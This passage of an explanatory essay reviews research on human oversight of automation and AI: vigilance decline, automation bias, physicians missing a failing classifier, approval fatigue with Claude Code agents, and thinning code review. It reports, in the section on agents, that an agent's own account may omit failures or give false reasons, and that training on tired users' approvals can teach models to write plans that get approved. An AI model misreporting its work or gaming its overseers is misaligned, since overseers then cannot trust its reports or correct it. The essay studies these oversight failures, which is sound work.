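Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, worked out the consequences for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to replace the operator with automation. But designers make errors too, and they leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator's two main duties are then to watch the automatic system and to take over when it goes wrong.

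Taking over requires skills that watching doesn't maintain. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level by hand quickly, with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the process no better than a beginner. When someone has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual.

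Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way. Operators who ran plants by hand might also arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have time to do that.

Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". A computer can weigh more measurements than a person, and do it faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why the operator's view of what is acceptable should prevail.

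Written procedures don't solve this, in her view. A company that trains its operators to follow instructions, then relies on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation, is asking for something it hasn't taught. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge relied more on reasoning than on measurement, and some of her argument fits AI poorly. Someone who reviews a letter drafted by an AI system doesn't need quick manual reactions and can usually stop to think. But the reviewer still has to know what a correct letter contains, and people mostly learn that by writing letters.

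### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She was citing Norman Mackworth's experiments. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies, British airmen on long wartime patrols over the Bay of Biscay were failing to notice German submarines on their radar, and they missed more the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a simulated radar display for two hours and found that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

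A 10% fall leaves the task far from impossible, so Bainbridge overstated the point. But many later experiments have confirmed the decline, and at least half of it usually comes in the first 15 minutes.

People may miss a signal because they can't distinguish it from the background, or because they want more evidence before they report it. In signal detection theory, "sensitivity" is the ability to distinguish signals from the background, and the "criterion" is the amount of evidence a person requires. In many of the later experiments, people's sensitivity didn't fall but their criterion rose, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were.

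Rarity has a similar effect on people who examine one image at a time, which is closer to what a reviewer of AI output does. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices. Again, mainly the criterion changes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

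The effect is hard to cure. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher, but only one helped people find more rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy was to insert short bursts of searches in which targets were common, and to tell people during the bursts whether their answers were right. It also produced more false alarms.

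Such experiments may exaggerate the problem for people who check AI. Caruso and colleagues cite several studies, including one on spotting road hazards, in which people missed rare targets more often than common ones only if the researchers gave them feedback on their answers. Reviewers at work seldom find out so quickly whether they were right.

### Why a better machine makes checking less rewarding

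Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 replies to customers, and 20 of them contain an error. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and flags 5% of the good replies. The reviewer therefore catches 12 errors, misses 8 and flags 49 good replies. Of the 61 flagged replies, 12 contain an error, or about one in five.

A newer system then makes only 2 errors in 1,000. If the reviewer works as before, about one objection in 43 is right. Colleagues who have to look into the other 42 will lose patience, and the reviewer will probably start to object less readily.

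Signal detection theory gives an idea of what that costs. It measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good replies flagged),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For this reviewer, d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. If the reviewer now flags only 1% of good replies, for which z is −2.33, the first term has to be about −0.43 for d′ to stay the same. That corresponds to catching only 33% of the errors. The table assumes that each reply takes two minutes to check.

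| | 20 errors | 2 errors, same reviewer | 2 errors, reviewer objects less readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 12 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Errors let through | 8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Good replies flagged | 49 | 50 | 10 |
| Objections that are right | 1 in 5 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 16 |
| Hours of checking per error caught | 3 | 28 | 50 |

Customers are much better off with the newer system, even with the more relaxed reviewer, because they receive about one faulty reply instead of eight. But the reviewer now contributes very little, and may do harm if somebody acts on their wrong objections. With the older system, the 12 catches outweigh the damage unless more than about a quarter of the wrong objections turn a good reply into a faulty one. With the newer system and the same reviewer, the benefit disappears if one wrong objection in 42 does so.

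### Complacency and automation bias

Reviewers who have other work to do will probably look less closely at a machine that is nearly always right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research and distinguishes two problems. Complacency occurs when people's other tasks draw their attention away from the automated one. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself.

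Both forms of automation bias occur with spelling checkers. A writer makes an error of omission by overlooking a misspelling because the software did not underline it, and an error of commission by accepting the software's wrong correction.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which occurred in teams as well as individuals. They attributed both problems largely to where people direct their attention. On that account, complacency is partly a sensible habit, because someone with three jobs who has seen one go right a thousand times has good reason to watch the other two.

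Experience protects people somewhat against a machine's mistakes, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

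The gap includes both the help radiologists got from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so we can't tell from these figures how they would have done alone. A 30% error rate is also far too high for a product a hospital would buy, but it should have made the errors easier to notice.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing classifier

Dratsch's radiologists faced errors scattered among correct answers. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) tested whether doctors would notice a system getting steadily worse. In the trial, 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with the help of what looked like an AI classifier. The researchers had in fact set its answers. They told the physicians that it had been 96% accurate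 in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, each sound also came with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue.

The physicians got 81% right in the first block, nine points below the AI, so overruling it did more harm than good. In the last block they got 58% right. They had rejected most of the AI's answers by then, but their score was only eight points better than guessing, since half the recordings were normal and half abnormal.

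Half the physicians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change it. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so tiredness or harder recordings don't easily explain the decline. In the last three blocks, the answers physicians gave with the AI's help were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than these first answers, so some physicians evidently had the right answer and gave it up.

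Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

Few real systems would fail on every patient, so the middle blocks are more informative than the last. The physicians also had no patient to examine and no other test results, either of which might have alerted them. Eighteen of the 48 were final-year medical students, although the results were much the same after adjusting for experience. The trial is small, but it shows that doctors can correct many of a machine's errors without realising it has broken down.

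### Checking figures and marks

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment in which errors were common. They recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. On each of ten screens, participants saw a table and a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers counted only the last seven screens, four of which showed a wrong figure.

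People judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. Someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%. More than half the figures were wrong, so the result can't be due to errors being rare.

People caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could recognize only by understanding the reporting rules. In Reason's terms, the first two kinds resemble slips and the third resembles mistakes. A reviewer who doesn't know the rules won't catch the third kind by looking more carefully.

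Beck and colleagues also asked half the participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. The paper's summary emphasizes this result, but the group also rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was no worse. Making it harder to object seems to raise people's criterion for rejecting a figure, much as rare errors do. That is a problem if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

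It made no clear difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. That is mildly encouraging, because it suggests people did not decide early whether to trust the system and then stop checking.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether experts treat the same error differently when they think an AI made it. The study showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise, a list of which of the five answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8, while the others saw one with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

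When the original mark was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark if the original had supposedly come from a colleague, and 1.6 points if it had supposedly come from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.5. When the original mark was too generous, the gaps were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

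The AI label therefore made a modest difference in only one direction. The teachers' reluctance to correct a colleague is just as striking, because they only had to count the correct answers and multiply by two. Some may have thought that certain answers deserved more credit than others, but the results still differed between the labels when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

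Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague.

### Does it help to decide first?

If seeing the machine's answer distorts people's judgement, they could record their own answer first. This would give an independent check, which nurses rarely manage on a busy ward. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that this and similar techniques reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, although people disliked the techniques that worked best.

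In the heart-sound trial, deciding first showed no benefit. The two groups did about equally well overall, but in the last block the physicians who had decided first got 52% right, against 65% for the others. With 24 people in each group, a gap of that size in a single block could be chance.

Deciding first keeps the first answer independent, but people can still abandon it when they see the machine disagrees. The physicians in this group grew less confident in their first answers as the trial went on, although those answers were no less accurate. They may have blamed themselves for disagreements that the AI had caused.

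A hospital could make better use of the first answers by recording them and tracking how often they differ from the AI's. Suppose that 75% of physicians' first answers are correct and that their errors are unrelated to the AI's. With two possible answers, a physician and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. If the AI is 90% accurate, they disagree in 30% of cases (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9). If its accuracy falls to 50%, they disagree in 50% of cases, and if it falls to zero, they disagree in 75%.

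No single physician would see much of a pattern in ten recordings, but the 24 physicians who decided first gave 240 first answers in each block. Anyone who looked at the total would clearly see a rise from 30% to 50%. However, deciding first means the physicians have to do all the work before they see the AI's suggestion, so the hospital saves little or no time.

### Explanations, warnings and accountability

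People may accept a bad answer from an AI because its explanation sounds good, though many designers hope explanations will make wrong answers easier to spot. Beck and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was right. A false explanation of a correct answer can also leave people with a wrong idea of how to do the task.

Warnings may only lower the reviewer's criterion for objecting, without making the reviewer any better at telling errors from good replies. Suppose a warning leads the reviewer of the customer replies to flag 10% of good replies instead of 5%. With the same sensitivity, the reviewer will catch about 73% of the errors instead of 60%. Out of 1,000 replies with 20 errors, that means roughly three more errors caught and 49 more wrong objections. The extra objections are worthwhile if an error could kill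 someone, but not if it would only annoy a customer.

In Beck's experiment, people who disliked AI behaved rather like reviewers who had heeded a warning. They caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, and they were more accurate overall. But Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have been better at the task for other reasons. An employer can't safely conclude that teaching people to distrust AI would make them more accurate.

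Evidence on accountability is mixed. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people who knew they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. An earlier study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation. In Beck's experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, but it was only £0.75, and a reward can't help people apply rules they don't understand.

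### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024, cited by Schlicker and colleagues) found in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own.

In one experiment, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, an AI identified 73%, and the two together identified 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored only 69%. People who know birds can probably tell which of the AI's answers to take seriously, but those who can barely distinguish a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding when to overrule a system that is better at it.

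This is a problem for human verification, because organisations most want to use AI where it outperforms their staff. Someone who is worse than the AI at a task overall can still help by catching errors that the AI makes and people don't, such as citing the wrong customer's account in a reply. But they have to know which errors those are and leave the AI's other answers unchanged.

Experts can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* examined how cardiologists reported heart scans of patients with a narrowed valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed severe narrowing in 20.6% of cases. The AI correctly identified every severe case that independent experts had confirmed, yet the cardiologists' reports changed little with its help. The most experienced cardiologists changed their reports least. With the AI, the cardiologists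 worked faster and agreed with each other more often.

In Dratsch's study, the most experienced radiologists were the least swayed by the advice, which protected their patients because the advice was wrong. Here the same independence left errors uncorrected. Training that only makes people more sceptical, or more trusting, will reduce one of these failures and increase the other.

### What happens to the skill

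Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned their skills by running the plants by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) offers some of the first direct evidence on whether AI erodes skills. Experienced doctors at four Polish centres had begun using software that highlights possible growths on the screen. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

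If the patients in the two periods were similar, the doctors were missing about one in five of the patients whose growths they would once have found. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients or doctors at random, so a change in the mix of patients or in workload could explain some of the fall. The doctors may also have kept their skill but stopped searching as hard. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people who had worked with AI were more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone.

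A doctor who has stopped searching hard may recover within days, while one who has lost the skill needs retraining. Trainees who have used the software from the start may never have learned to search without it. The Polish study provides no evidence about them because its doctors were already experienced.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them practice on a simulator. In a hospital, regular practice without the software could give some patients a worse examination. Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations whose findings are already known, and learn what they missed without harming any patient.

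## Human approval of AI agents and AI-written work

Many people who check AI see only a small part of the work, unlike a doctor using colonoscopy software, who still sees the whole picture on the screen and can search it without help. An AI agent carries out long tasks by itself with tools such as a command line or a web browser, and the programmer using it may have to approve each command before it runs. Other programmers review AI-written code before it goes into their company's product. Judges, caseworkers and police officers sign decisions about people's lives after seeing a computer's score. All of these people can say no, and laws and company policies depend on them to do so when something is wrong.

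### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which Article 14 calls automation bias.

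Requiring that reviewers be aware of automation bias is a modest demand, because people can know about the bias and still give in to it, as the experiments on training and instructions showed. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a company could believe it complies without measuring whether its reviewers catch any.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a wanted person's face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But they all start from the computer's answer, so their checks are primed, like most of the nurses' double checks in Sydney. The requirement also doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these authorities are among the most likely users.

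None of this is binding yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and under the new *Article 113* the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring and policing. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. In the amending regulation, the EU cited delays in preparing the technical standards companies need to comply.

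### Green's case against relying on a reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an official click "approve". Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

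Green argues that most research gives little reason to expect any of these to work. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode computer recommendations that defendants be released before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Not every override is an error, because a judge who detains more people than the computer recommends may care more about preventing crime, but the racial difference is harder to defend.

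He also argues that lawmakers and the public worry less about a faulty system if a person has the final word, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt one. He adds that when the system fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer.

Green's main example is the arrest of an innocent man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and commanding officer both faced discipline. Yet, by Green's account, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the system. The usual excuse, that errors were too rare to keep people alert, cannot apply to a system that was wrong so often.

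Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a computer's risk score when sentencing if they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have given the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence. If the score does change sentences, its quality matters, and judges' discretion does not guarantee that the score is good. A defender of the court could answer that judges already weigh probation reports this way, letting the reports affect some sentences without deciding any. That is coherent, but someone would still have to show that judges weigh the score well.

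### The case for keeping a person

Supporters of these rules want more from a reviewer than accuracy. Someone who has lost a benefit can ask an official to explain the decision and consider circumstances missing from the database. A named official can also be held responsible for the result. Twelve of the laws in Green's survey give people a right to human review after an automated decision. Green replies that this right puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to use it.

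Reviewers do sometimes prevent harm. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an incident in which a human reviewer stopped an AI agent's harmful contribution. Such cases show that a reviewer can be worth having, but they don't show how often one would succeed.

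Whether Green or his opponents are right about a particular rule depends largely on what the agency would do without it. Suppose a system makes 100 wrong decisions a year and a reviewer catches 30 of them. If the agency would have bought the system anyway, the rule prevents 30 wrong decisions a year. But if the agency's old method made only 50, and lawmakers allowed the change because of the reviewer, the result is 20 more wrong decisions a year than before. Green proposes that agencies publicly justify both the system and the use of a reviewer before they start.

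### How people approve an agent's actions

Anthropic has published some of the few figures on human approval of agents' actions. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who keep clicking "approve" eventually "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", which Anthropic's engineers call approval fatigue. In August 2026, the company reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of these requests.

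A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests. A better measure is how often users refuse the dangerous ones, which Anthropic also tested. According to Hyrax, a software site that reported the results, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

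Fatigue can explain why the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed about five in six when they were fresh. Shorter sessions and more breaks would leave most of the problem unsolved. The testers may have trusted the agent from the start or failed to recognise the danger. A command to delete a folder looks much the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a customer database.

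The test also suggests that a person would add little to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 commands. If people's catches were unrelated to the classifier's, a person would catch about 16 of those, or about six after a long run of requests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this comparison, because it was replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default for most customers. It reports that business customers who adopted the new mode ship about 25% more code changes. A classifier that blocked many harmless commands would also score well on a test of dangerous ones. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a favorable choice of test alone to explain.

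Users appear to be more critical of an agent's plans than of its individual requests, rejecting 39% of plans, according to Hyrax. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests with little scrutiny. That may be right, though people also reject a plan because it makes them realise they want something else. A plan is at least easier to judge, since it describes the whole job in ordinary language and the user knows what the job is for.

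Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have switched from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The Decoder adds that they may also be setting more ambitious tasks, and that the product keeps improving, so the figures don't isolate the effect of growing trust.

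### How agents wear down the people who oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". The person who approves an agent's actions is usually also its user, and every refusal delays the job they are trying to finish. To judge a request properly, the user has to remember the goal, the plan and what the agent has done so far, and imagine what could go wrong. Much of this information is in logs that grow faster than anyone can read them.

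People cope by taking short cuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions save time and are often true. The developers also write less code themselves, so their skills may fade, as Bainbridge expected would happen to plant operators.

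Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge's operators did not face, since a power station's control system was not trained on which alarms its operators ignored. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. When a tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success, training makes the next version better at writing plans that tired users approve, even if nobody intends this.

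The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Research on automation bias and fading skill is extensive, though much of it comes from other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and a developer could break the loop by having someone check a sample of approvals before training on them.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They point out that someone using a search engine reads the results and then decides what to do, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. That difference is real, but the rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests some adaptation, though it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

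Paid reviewers take shortcuts too. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) recounts a report that several contractors hired to grade the answers of OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having an AI do the grading.

### More code than people can read

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague traditionally reviews before they take effect, rose from 21.2 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90% of the changes to AI.

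The number of changes at the company roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each had about twice as many to review. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it carefully, or may have approved it without checking, much as surgical teams sometimes tick checklist items they haven't done.

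AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developer. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

Despite all this, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI-written changes were larger than the others, which makes the result more impressive. It is the best evidence here that a company can cut back human review without an obvious disaster. The lost reviews may have been catching little, or perhaps the automated reviewers caught much of what people would have.

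Reversion is a narrow measure of quality, though. A developer reverts a change only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and finds the change easier to undo than to repair. Developers will probably revert a change that crashes the login page, but not one that adds a security hole nobody has found yet, or working code that nobody can understand a year later. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain.

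AI may also change what developers do when they find a fault. If an agent can repair it in ten minutes, they have less reason to revert the change. By the study's estimate, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

Reversions per developer grew about 1.4-fold, but changes as a whole grew faster, so the share of changes that were reverted did not rise. The study did not measure how many faults reached customers. Its results support its conclusion that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't show that review had become unnecessary.

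Studies of open-source projects disagree on how much people still review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of accepted changes written by a person and an AI together had received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and that the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people accounted for it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by about half from early 2024, even on changes with no trace of AI. Review seems to have become less thorough for everyone, perhaps because the same reviewers have more to read.

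### When the system knows more than its checker

The reviewers at He's company were short of time, but most could have understood any one change if they had studied it. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered a different difficulty in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web search, got 49 of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3.

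At first the AI seemed to have got several more problems wrong. The researchers consulted the specialists who had written those problems, and the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions showed that the AI had answered all of those problems correctly.

When two nurses disagree about a dose, they can look at the label together and settle it in a minute. Disagreement with a system like Astra is harder to interpret. Imagine 1,000 such problems, an expert who gets 90% of them right and an AI that gets 98% right. If their errors are unrelated and they never make the same wrong answer, they will disagree on 118 problems:

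- on 98, the AI is right and the expert is wrong;
- on 18, the expert is right and the AI is wrong;
- on 2, both are wrong.

If the company always uses the expert's answer, it ends up with 100 wrong answers, compared with 20 if it had accepted the AI's work unchecked. The expert's work is still useful, because all 20 of the AI's errors are among the 118 problems on which the two disagree. But somebody has to work through those problems again without assuming that the expert is right. To find these disagreements, the expert also has to solve all 1,000 problems, which can take up to a day each.

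The physicists could still recognise their mistakes when they looked again, so they had kept the ability to judge the answers, but only within their own specialities. Chandra and colleagues needed dozens of contributors to write the set, and they doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of it. A laboratory that received all 50 answers would probably have nobody who could check most of them.

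People have often signed off on work they could not do themselves. A minister approves a bridge without checking the engineer's calculations, relying on other engineers to have checked them. This works because there are plenty of engineers, and they can check a bridge in about the time their colleagues took to design it. It is much less practical when AI answers cost $3 each and arrive faster than the few qualified people can read them.

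Chandra and colleagues' problems were also unusually easy to mark, since each had a definite numerical answer and used known techniques. A new theory, a policy recommendation or a long computer program has no answer key. Even a qualified checker may lack the records needed to check the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the records needed to reproduce a particular run for only 38%.

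### How this differs from earlier checks

| | Earlier human checks | Checks on AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | A colleague's output limited the number of checks. | An agent can produce more in an hour than a person can read in a day. |
| Speed | The surgical team or flight crew paused until the check was over. | The work is fast and the check is slow, so each check causes a noticeable delay. |
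| Expertise | The checker could usually do the job too. | The checker may be worse at the job than the system, or unable to do it. |
| Feedback | Infection counts and crashes exposed some failures, often late. | A security flaw may stay hidden for years, and a wrongly refused benefit may never come to light. |
| Plausible errors | Many errors were slips, which a second person could see. | Wrong answers can be as fluent and well presented as right ones. |

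Volume and speed are old problems that AI agents make worse. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request needs a minute's thought, the user spends over three hours a day on approvals. A company can deal with that by hiring more reviewers or asking for fewer approvals, but hiring more reviewers doesn't help if they also lack the expertise to judge the requests.

In some respects AI is easier to check than a colleague. A programmer can repeatedly reject an agent's work without offending anyone, whereas the junior doctor in England could not question the consultant's way of inserting catheters. An agent can also keep a record of every step. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's own account of its work may leave out failures or give reasons that did not drive its actions, so the reviewer needs that record as well as the agent's explanation.

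Plausible errors may become a bigger problem as systems improve. In Chandra and colleagues' tests, some of the weaker models applied formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional problem, a mistake an expert would have noticed. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems, made subtler errors. In one, it used starting data from a relevant published paper instead of the data specified in the question. A reviewer who looked up the paper would have found that the numbers matched. A company that tests its reviewers on this year's system therefore can't assume that they will catch the same share of next year's errors, because the remaining errors will probably be the hardest to see.

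## What could make human verification of AI dependable

Hiring more reviewers won't help a company catch errors that none of them can recognise. Researchers have proposed changing the work around the reviewer instead, mostly by borrowing methods from aviation, nuclear power and hospitals. Hardly anyone has tested these proposals on AI work, so the case for each depends largely on how well its mechanism fits the problem.

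### People and AI as one high reliability organisation

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Dietterich (2018) argued that where errors could be catastrophic, an AI and the people around it must together work as a high reliability organisation. He took the habits that researchers had observed on aircraft carriers and in power plants and asked what those habits would require of the AI.

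He wanted AI systems to monitor themselves, the people they work with and their surroundings for anomalies, near misses and unexpected side effects. He also wanted them to have a model of what they and their operators are good at, so that each problem goes to somebody who can handle it.

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 replies to customers, with 20 errors among them. It marks 50 replies as doubtful, and those contain 15 of the errors. A reviewer can spend ten minutes on each marked reply and finish in about eight hours, whereas spending two minutes on every reply would take about 33 hours. But five errors remain among the 950 unmarked replies, and a reviewer who has learned to rely on the marks probably won't look for them. Those five may also be the most serious, because an AI that has misread a customer's contract may not detect any reason to mark its reply.

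Dietterich also argued against using AI where the people around it cannot be highly reliable. South Wales Police tried face recognition at 15 public events. The alarms led officers to 234 people with outstanding warrants, but another 2,451 alarms were false, so fewer than one in eleven was right. An officer at a desk can compare the photographs before anyone makes an arrest, but an officer wearing a body camera and facing someone who may be armed can't, and Dietterich found it hard to imagine organising the work in a way that would change this.

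His most ambitious proposal was for the AI to watch the team for overconfidence, complacency and similar faults, with the power to halt operations when it detects them. Calling off a carrier landing does little harm, but a hospital can't always pause. If the AI often stopped work for poor reasons, staff would look for ways round it, as nurses did with the barcode scanner.

Dietterich wrote a short note suggesting research directions, and he reported no test of these ideas. The closest precedent he mentions is the US Navy's Aegis cruisers, which have an autonomous defence system. After one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Navy adopted high reliability practices on these ships. Dietterich doesn't say whether the practices prevented similar mistakes.

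### Can an AI company copy an aircraft carrier?

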